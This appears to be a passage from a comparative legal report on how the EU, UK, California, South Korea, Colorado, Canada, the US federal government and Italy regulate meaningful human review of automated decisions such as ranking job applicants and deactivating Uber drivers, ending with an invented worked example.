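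Ola's case involved less argument over a human reviewer. Its drivers wanted to see the data behind their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. According to WageIndicator's summary, the privacy policy before the court described automated decision-making without human intervention. A lower court had already found in 2021 that Ola made automated decisions about its drivers. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found this about any workers.

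On appeal, the main issue was whether such routine decisions affected drivers seriously enough. In the Uber and Ola cases, the court found that several did, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores. It ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court considered a complete refusal disproportionate, given how unexplained dismissals and penalties affected drivers. Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling in October 2023, with a penalty of €584,000.

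The judgments also gave companies another reason to involve a person in a decision. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the request for information as well. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and the people affected then have just as much reason to want an explanation. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated.

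When Metikoš wrote, the draft AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act grants one for significant decisions that deployers base on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. This right applies even when a human is involved, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter approve the system's output.

### The Uber fine of 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. The regulator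 found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

Human involvement was a simpler question here than in the Amsterdam judgments. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the regulator did not need to decide how much review is enough. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, did say that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). On that view, a review the following week does not satisfy Article 22 if the driver is already offline and losing income.

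Uber disputes the facts and has appealed. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports the company's claims that it never automated a permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also says that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and argues from this figure that the fine is disproportionate. If a court accepts that employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, it will have to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, whether their review was more than symbolic. For the suspensions, the argument may depend on whether a short loss of work is significant enough for the law to apply.

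Uber says that it now has people review cases and lets drivers challenge a suspension, and the regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. The structure of Article 22 encourages companies to add people in this way, but that will not work for every decision. A class action in the Netherlands, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 by using software to choose which driver is offered each ride and set the pay for it. No company could have an employee review every ride before it is offered to a driver. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or change the system.

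Regulators will probably look closely at recruitment next. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

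Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A recruiter who merely adopts a predicted performance score therefore has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who checks whether applicants hold a required licence.

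Article 22B still restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means using sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is based entirely on processing to which the person has explicitly consented, or if a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance.

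For other personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three special grounds, though it still needs an ordinary lawful basis. As safeguards, Article 22C instead requires the organisation to give people information about the decisions it takes about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Under the old article, an employer without a special ground had to involve a recruiter or break the law, which gave it a strong incentive to fake a recruiter's involvement. It can now openly let software reject applicants, as long as it explains the decision and provides a person they can turn to. For many employers, this may cost less than a sham review and carry less legal risk. Applicants would get a clearer account of what happened, but fewer would have a person consider their case before rejection. The old incentive largely remains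 where sensitive data is involved, because adding a person can still make a prohibited decision lawful.

Article 22D lets a minister declare, by regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve, that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The minister could use this power to settle what the Act leaves vague, for instance by declaring that approving a batch of rejections with one click never counts. The minister can also add to the safeguards.

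The same Act applies different tests to the police and the intelligence services. For the police, the rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the test is whether a decision is "entirely" automated, and a decision does not count as such if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, it would be enough that an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at the decision. The recruiter's click on "confirm" would also be enough, though it would probably fail the test for employers.

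### The UK regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses the abbreviation ADM for automated decision-making, and gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
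- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The second and third criteria largely repeat the European guidelines. The fourth goes further. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the capacity of the person involved. A recruiter with full authority to reorder the list would still not count as meaningfully involved without understanding where the software tends to go wrong. The employer may depend on the software company for that knowledge.

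The ICO says that the person should apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Spot checks are not sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the recruiter studies 40 of the 400 applications closely and lets the software's ranking stand for the rest, the other 360 decisions are solely automated, and the employer must provide the safeguards for them. Reading a sample may still help reveal that the software disadvantages older applicants, and so be a useful part of human oversight under a law like the AI Act, but the UK rules still apply to the unread applications.

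A person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Nobody reviews the case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The option to appeal later is a safeguard, but it does not make the decision any less automated. People who design the system or only enter data into it are not meaningfully involved either, because they do not influence the particular outcome.

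In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can compare the record with what happened, for instance by checking whether the trains were running. A recruiter who sees that the software predicts poor performance has no such fact to check. The ICO acknowledges in the draft that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully.

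None of the five criteria sets a minimum time for each case or an expected rate of disagreement. An employer could train its recruiter, give the recruiter full authority and still allow ten seconds for each application. The ICO would have to argue that nobody can consider the relevant factors in ten seconds, which is plausible, but the same argument would be easier to dispute if the recruiter had two minutes. The ICO does advise organisations to record how the person took part, which would give it records to examine.

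Some organisations fall within the rules without realising it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Thirty employers are too few for a reliable national estimate, but the finding suggests that token human involvement is not always a deliberate attempt to avoid the law. An employer may believe that a recruiter is in charge because a recruiter's name is on the process. The ICO also notes in its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

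An employer that does automate its decisions must provide more than a general privacy notice. Slaughter and May reads the draft as requiring that people receive information specific to their own decision, including the aspects of their case that influenced it. This would be hard with software that can rank people but cannot indicate why someone received a particular rank.

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also due to produce a statutory code of practice on the subject. The five criteria may therefore change, but Articles 22A to 22D already bind employers.

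### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations approved them that September. The rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which protects employees and job applicants as well as consumers. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, and those that start later must comply from their first use.

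The rules cover computer systems that use personal information to wholly or substantially replace human decision-making. The agency narrowed this definition during drafting. Technology replaces human decision-making if a business uses it without human involvement. According to National Law Review's *The CCPA and Automated Decision-Making Technologies (ADMT)* (2025), human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

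All three parts are necessary. A recruiter who understands the score and may overrule it still does not count if they look only at the score and never open an application. California's binding rule thus contains much of what the ICO has so far put only in draft guidance. The words "review and analyze" leave the same uncertainty about how long or how carefully the recruiter must look.

If the employer's process meets the definition of human involvement, these rules do not apply to the software. Otherwise, if the decision concerns employment, housing, lending, education or healthcare, the business's main duties are to notify people before using the software, give them information about its use on request, and let them opt out. If a job applicant opts out, the employer must consider the application without letting the software decide it.

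A business can avoid having to offer the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer that offers the opt-out must provide an alternative process for everyone who chooses it before the decision, while one that offers appeals needs a reviewer only for rejected applicants who object. Most employers would presumably expect fewer appeals than opt-outs, since a rejected applicant may prefer to apply for another job.

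Under a further exception for hiring, an employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the technology solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that meets these conditions can let software reject applicants without involving a recruiter or offering an appeal, as long as it gives the required notice and answers requests for information. Its legal position then depends on showing that the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate, without relying on a recruiter to catch errors. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay.

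## Laws that require human supervision or review

Many of the duties in Article 22 of the GDPR and similar laws no longer apply once a recruiter takes a real part in the decision. South Korea and Colorado instead require a person to supervise the system or to review its results on request. Canada and the United States have similar rules for their own government departments, and Italy reserves some decisions for doctors and judges.

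### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes it as the world's first general AI law to be fully in force. Article 34 lists measures that a company must take if it provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it. One is, in Park's literal translation, "to assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) translates the key words as "human management and supervision".

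Article 34 gives no further detail about human oversight. It has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and it does not require the overseer to have any particular competence or authority. The other items in the list are a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results, a plan for protecting users, and documents for verifying what the company has done.

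High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of the areas the Act lists. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas range from drinking water and nuclear facilities to the assessment of schoolchildren. They also include judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". Based on the Act's wording alone, software that ranks job applicants would very likely qualify.

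### What the Korean decree and guidelines add

The Act leaves the details to an enforcement decree, which took effect on the same day. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, the company must post the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise its high-impact AI at its premises or on its website. It must also publish its user protection measures and the main points of its risk management and explanation plans, though it may leave out trade secrets. For five years, it must keep the documents that verify its measures.

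The EU AI Act requires an employer to assign an overseer but not to publish the overseer's name. Publishing the name makes it easy to check that someone holds the job and gives people somewhere to send complaints, but it does not show whether that person has the time or authority to act on them.

The Ministry of Science and ICT has also issued guidelines, which are more detailed and much closer to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Park lists four items under human oversight. While developing the system, the company should set standards for when people become involved and methods for involving them, such as a kill switch. Once the system is running, the company should inspect it regularly and train staff. The law firm Baker Botts describes the same guidelines as covering when and how people can intervene, mechanisms to interrupt the system and roll it back, inspection schedules, and training on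 the model's scope, its limitations and how to escalate problems.

Baker Botts presents all of this as required, but only some of it is binding. The Act obliges companies to take their measures "in accordance with Presidential Decree", so the rules on publication and record-keeping are binding. For the finer details, Article 34 only allows the minister to "recommend" that companies comply. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the decree and guidelines together "interpretive rather than legally binding", which seems right for the guidelines but not for the decree. Park also notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts. A company that names a supervisor and keeps its files can therefore reasonably argue that it has complied, even if it has no way to roll the system back.

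### Whom the Korean duty reaches

The ministry reads the Act as covering companies that develop AI or supply it to others, but not companies that only use it. Park gives the example of hiring software that one firm develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose among applicants. The first two have duties under the Act. The third, the employer, is a "user", and most of the Act's protections are for users. The job applicant is an "affected person", whom the Act protects mainly through an impact assessment that companies need only make an effort to carry out.

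The overseer named on the website will therefore normally work for the software company, and the Act gives the employer's recruiter no role. Park objects that developers usually have no direct contact with the people affected and no practical way to intervene once a customer is using the system. If customers shared their data, someone at the software company might notice that the rankings had shifted against older applicants across many customers, but could hardly know that one employer had overlooked a good candidate. Park thinks the ordinary meaning of the Korean text covers deployers too, as the EU AI Act does, and a court could still adopt that reading.

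The guidelines also narrow the duty. The Act lists employment assessments without qualification, but according to Park's summary, the guideline on classification covers only "fully automated hiring". For loans, it covers certain reviews that AI significantly affects. Park concludes that uses with a human in the loop have largely fallen outside the high-impact category. If the recruiter decides whom to interview, the ranking software probably does not count as high-impact, so nobody would have to supervise it.

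South Korea's duty to provide human oversight applies mainly to systems that work without people, and a company can avoid it by adding a person. This gives companies the same incentive as Article 22 of the GDPR to exaggerate what a recruiter does. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI largely avoid creating that incentive.

The duty covers few systems at present. The ministry has said that hardly anything qualifies yet except self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over, at least in certain conditions. But the decree exempts self-driving cars, nuclear facilities, digital medical products and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors.

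Penalties are light. According to Shin & Kim, the sanction for breaching Article 34 is an order to correct the problem. Fines under the Act, including those for defying such an order, go no higher than 30 million won (about $20,000). The duties already apply, but the ministry has announced a grace period for investigations and fines that will last until at least 22 January 2027. Until it ends, the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

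The Act may soon change. South Korea's presidential council on AI, of which Park is a member, has criticised the Act's regulatory provisions as unclear and hard to enforce, and has called for amendments.

### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it with a lighter one. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it drops the old requirements for risk management and impact assessments, and instead requires companies to notify people, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review.

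The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, covers technology that "materially influences" decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Job applicants who live in Colorado have the same rights as consumers.

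The law firm ZwillGen points out that the act, unlike California's regulations, has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. An employer whose recruiter reads every application is therefore still covered if the software's ranking affects who gets an interview. The employer could argue that the recruiter would have chosen the same people anyway, but that would be difficult to show if the recruiter read four hundred applications in the order the software ranked them.

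The employer must tell applicants about the software before using it to influence a decision. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and explain the person's rights. The applicant can then request instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data and "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration".

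The act does not require anyone to review a decision before that request. Unlike Article 26 of the EU AI Act, it also imposes no general duty to supervise the software while it runs. If the software wrongly rejects three hundred people and four object, the employer has to reconsider only those four decisions.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

The definition requires a review by an individual whom the deployer designates and who:

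- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs, and the principal factors that produced it.

The requirement that the reviewer have authority also appears in the European guidelines on Article 22. Because the deployer must designate the reviewer, an employer cannot leave complaints to whoever happens to receive them. But the act does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the original decision. A recruiter who rejected an applicant could review that same rejection, and would have an obvious reason to uphold it.

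The reviewer must look at "primary evidence", which in recruitment presumably means the application and not the software's score or summary. This is one of the more practical requirements in any of these laws, because an authority can check whether the reviewer opened the file. The requirement covers only "available" evidence, so an employer can reasonably say that it need not interview the applicant or collect new references, although the Amsterdam court in the Uber case gave weight to such an interview.

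Colorado's rule against defaulting to the output addresses automation bias more directly than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. In Colorado, a reviewer who defers to the software has not conducted a meaningful review, however well trained that reviewer is. A reviewer may still agree with the software after reading the application and forming a view.

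A recruiter who thinks carefully and one who simply trusts the score may both write "rejection upheld", so a single file will seldom show which happened. A pattern across files might. If an employer upheld all six hundred rejections, and the reviewer closed each file within a minute, the attorney general would have good evidence that the reviewer defaulted to the score. The act requires deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years. Its examples include software versions, changelogs and documents on mitigation, but not the time spent on each review or the share of decisions that reviewers overturned.

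The act requires that the reviewer have access to information but does not expressly require the reviewer to understand it. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator is stricter on this point.

The Colorado employer also depends on the software company, which the act calls the developer. The developer must disclose the system's intended uses and known limitations and, where applicable, supply instructions for human review. The list of required disclosures does not mention the principal factors behind an output. The developer also has a broader duty to supply necessary information, but this covers what the employer needs for its notices to applicants, not for the review. An employer may therefore have to secure information about the principal factors by contract. The definition also does not require disclosure of source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

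### Limits on the Colorado right

The employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act instead required appeals to allow for human review if technically feasible. A person can nearly always read a job application, so that limit would rarely have excused an employer. The new limit depends on cost. An employer that rejects 50,000 applicants and receives 5,000 requests for review would need more than 400 hours to spend five minutes on each. It could argue that this is commercially unreasonable, although it saved far more time by not having people read the original applications.

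The act does not define "commercially reasonable". It also does not specify whether an employer may refuse a review altogether if a full one costs too much, or must offer one it can afford. A cheaper review might not meet the definition of a meaningful one.

The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these rights by 1 January 2027, after a public comment period and at least one hearing. The rules could answer both questions, but the deadline is the day the duties start, so employers may have little time to adjust. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work in its 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

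Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company normally has 60 days to correct it before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An applicant whose request goes unanswered cannot sue under this act, but can still sue under existing discrimination law. Many insurers and health-care organisations follow other rules for their main business, though the act still covers them as employers.

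On 9 April 2026, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the 2024 act in federal court on First Amendment free speech grounds. The complaint predates the new act, which replaces the 2024 version. Even if xAI's arguments are sound, the company would need to rework them before they could threaten the right to human review.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada has no general AI law. According to Park, the bill that contained one lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and has revised it several times, including in 2025. The directive binds federal departments when they use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. It does not apply to private employers.

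The Canadian directive varies the human role according to a decision's likely impact. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score and places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact and easily reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible, lasting effects.

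At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points, and a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also increase with the level, up to recurring courses at Level IV. For example, a system that approves simple claims for a small benefit might run by itself, while an official would have to decide a case in which someone could lose their right to stay in the country.

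This is clearer for departments than Article 14's "appropriate and proportionate", because the level determines whether a person must make the decision. It also makes the questionnaire important, and each department fills it in for its own system. A department that has taken enough measures to reduce risk gets a deduction from its score, which can move a borderline system from Level III to Level II, where no person has to decide. Safeguards can therefore replace the human decision-maker, which may be sensible if they work.

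The directive specifies less about the quality of the final decision. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has still formally made the decision. The directive's training and explanation requirements make such automatic approval less likely, but the directive has no equivalent to Colorado's rule against defaulting to the system's output.

### United States federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law on AI oversight, but the White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, applies stricter practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This threshold is higher than Colorado's, which an output meets if it is more than a minimal factor in the outcome. An agency could avoid the stricter practices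 by arguing that a score is one consideration among several.

Under the memorandum, agencies must train the people who operate high-impact systems and ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, each system must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should, where appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

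Agencies must also test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards and assess its impact. Park contrasts this with South Korea, where the impact assessment is the job of suppliers, who do not deal with the affected people and must imagine how customers will use the product. A federal agency assesses a system that it will use itself, on people it deals with, and can consider how many staff it has to supervise the system.

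Memorandum M-25-21 lets each agency decide how many overseers to have, how much time they get and what share of cases they see. It gave agencies a year to adopt the required practices, after which they were to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system with a written justification. The budget office can also rewrite the rules without Congress, as it did when M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from March 2024.

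### Decisions that Italy reserves to people

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, supplements the EU AI Act. It specifies which decisions in some professions must be made by a person.

In the courts, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. In health care, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but medical professionals must always make the decision. Patients also have a right to know that AI is in use. The law also allows AI to assist in public administration, but the official remains solely responsible for the decision.

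These rules prohibit some arrangements that the EU AI Act would allow. Under Article 14, a court could in principle use a high-risk system that produced rulings by itself, as long as a person could effectively oversee and stop it. The requirement that final decision-making in the courts remain human appears only in the Act's non-binding preamble. In Italy, a judge must be involved in the ruling, however accurate the software is.

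The Italian law is less specific about how the judge or doctor should use the software's output. It does not require them to examine the evidence before seeing a recommendation, or to record why they accepted it. A judge who adopts a draft ruling after a quick reading has still formally made the decision, and a party who suspects the judge simply followed the software would have to find grounds for appeal in the ruling itself.

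## What the overseer must have, and what the laws leave open

Most of the laws described so far set conditions for the overseer, mainly about whether the person is trained, understands the system and can overrule it. They set far fewer rules for the work itself, such as how many cases one person may handle or how many errors that person should catch.

### The laws compared

The table covers six laws that can apply when a private employer recruits. "Required" means that the law sets the condition, "advised" means that only official guidance does, and "silent" means that neither does. The guidance included is the European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the ICO's draft of March 2026 and the South Korean science ministry's guidelines. The Colorado row covers the act but not the state's new rules.

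In the GDPR, UK and California rows, the conditions describe what counts as human involvement. An employer that does not meet them must follow the rules on automated decisions instead.

| Law | Training or competence | Authority to change the outcome | Information about the system | Evidence to be considered | Timing of the human's part | Number of people | Independence | Time or workload | Records | Proof that oversight works |
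|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Required | Required | Silent | Required (while in use) | Required for biometric matches only | Required for biometric matches only | Silent | Required (system logs) | Silent |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Advised | Advised | Silent | Advised | Required (before the decision) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Advised | Silent |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Required (before the decision) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Advised | Silent |
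| California regulations | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required (before the decision) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Advised | Advised | Advised | Silent | Advised | Silent | Silent | Silent | Required | Silent |
| Colorado's act | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required (after the decision, on request) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Required | Silent |

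The laws largely agree on the overseer's attributes but set few requirements for the overseer's working conditions or results. Of the 18 cells for training, authority and information, 17 contain a condition. This agreement is weaker than the count suggests, because in eight of the 17 only guidance sets the condition. Only two of the 24 cells for number, independence, time and proof contain a condition, and both come from the EU's rule on biometric matches.

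The laws differ on what evidence the human overseer must consider. California and Colorado focus on decisions about individuals and require the human to consider information other than the system's score. The EU AI Act and the South Korean act focus on the system in operation and do not require the overseer to review any individual's file.

The requirements in the records column are also weaker than they look. The EU's logs record what the system did, and South Korea's documents show what measures a company took. Neither has to show how long a person spent on a case or why they agreed with the software.

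Rules for government departments follow a similar pattern. Canada's directive sets training requirements by impact level and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels. The US memorandum lets each agency decide how many overseers to assign, how much time they get and what share of cases they review.

### What the laws leave unspecified

None of the six laws, and none of the guidance counted in the table, settles the following matters:

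- how long an overseer should spend on a case, or how many cases one person may handle in a day;
- how many overseers a system needs, except for biometric matches;
- whether the overseer may report to the manager who wants the work finished quickly;
- whether the overseer should form a view before seeing the system's output;
- what proportion of the system's errors the overseer should catch;
- how many correct outputs the overseer may wrongly change while looking for errors;
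- who checks the overseer's work, and what must follow if it is poor.

The EU AI Act does not set the share of cases that a person must review, and in Colorado the number of reviews depends on how many people ask for one. The ICO limits the choice somewhat, because it does not accept spot checks as human involvement.

An employer can legitimately reduce the number of cases that need a person. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a simple rule a human set in advance does not make a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software turn away the others. An employer could presumably likewise let software reject applicants who lack a licence the job requires.

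### The exceptions

The EU's rule on biometric matches requires two people to check each match separately but does not set how long they must take, so two hurried people could satisfy its wording. Uber's risk team also had two reviewers, and the Amsterdam court still found that three of its decisions were solely automated.

Colorado's rule-makers set more detailed requirements for how oversight should be structured. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation, and automated decision-making technology could not assist with the review.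 The company had 45 days to complete the review and give the applicant specific reasons.

The draft also required companies to record the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available, a written justification and the times of each review. The act's examples of records do not include review times.

One sentence in the draft came close to a test of performance by treating a full reversal of the original decision as an indication that the review had been meaningful. But a reversal shows only that the reviewer disagreed, whether they corrected a bad rejection or wrongly overturned a sound one.

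The draft also accepted some minimal reviews. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer need only confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence.

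Businesses still objected after the department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the rule on human review remained more prescriptive than the act. Crenshaw said the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but it also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. The objection is stronger on independence and deadlines for the review, which the act does not mention.

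The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter. Staney reports that the rules presume the software materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranked, scored or recommended the applicant and the employer reviewed that output before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including how much time they had, what other material they considered and whether they could depart from the software's result.

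The time spent on a check therefore matters legally in Colorado, although Staney mentions no minimum. A rushed check, though not itself a breach, makes it harder for the employer to show that the software had no material influence. An employer that cannot show this must provide the notices and reviews that the act requires.

Crenshaw had criticised the October version of this presumption, which applied when the output matched the outcome. It would apply even to a careful recruiter who independently agreed with accurate software, and employers might see less point in paying for careful review. This objection has some merit, but the employer holds the evidence that could show independent judgment, while a rejected applicant has almost no way of obtaining it. The legislature also seems to have expected such a rule. The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill, as the Senate amended it on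 6 May, expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions to clarify "materially influence".

### An invented example: 18 seconds per application

This example and its figures are invented. In 2028, an employer recruits in the EU, the UK, South Korea, California and Colorado, and all six laws cover it. It receives 1,200 applications a week. Its software, which went on the market after the EU's high-risk duties began, ranks them and marks the lowest 1,000 for rejection. One recruiter has six hours to check the ranking, or 18 seconds for each application. The software wrongly marks 50 people for rejection. The recruiter catches 15 of these mistakes, or 30%, and the other 35 people lose their chance of an interview.

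The employer's records would show the 15 overruled rejections but would not distinguish the 35 missed errors from the 950 correct rejections. To find those errors, someone would have to reread at least a sample of the rejected applications, and none of the six laws expressly requires that.

Under the EU AI Act, the employer would be in breach if the recruiter had no relevant training or could not restore a rejected applicant. It would also be in breach if it did not provide a second reader when the software company's instructions called for one. The Act's own two-person rule would not apply, because the software does not identify anyone biometrically.

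The Act does not settle whether 18 seconds is enough or whether 30% is too low. An authority could argue that a recruiter with so little time lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The employer could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources, and the software company could add that a recruiter with more time would oversee the system adequately. Spending two minutes on each application would take 40 hours a week, roughly the work of one full-time recruiter, and nothing in the Act clearly obliges the employer to hire one.

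The 15 reversals are good evidence that the recruiter had real influence, and better evidence than Uber produced in Amsterdam, but they concern other applicants. A rejected applicant could still argue that the decision in her own case was solely automated, since the Amsterdam court reached different results for different drivers of the same company. If she is right, the employer is in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR unless it has one of the three permitted grounds and provides the accompanying safeguards. Article 22 sets no minimum review time for meaningful human involvement.

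**United Kingdom.** The recruiter looks at every application, so this is not a spot check. Eighteen seconds is probably too short to take the relevant data into account, but the ICO's draft sets no minimum. If the check falls short, the employer may still reject people automatically, unless it has used sensitive data without meeting one of the special conditions. The employer would be in breach if it failed to provide the safeguards, such as a person applicants can turn to.

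If 400 of the applicants lack a required licence and the employer excludes them by a fixed rule, the recruiter has 27 seconds for each of the remaining 800. That is more time, but it hardly changes the legal argument.

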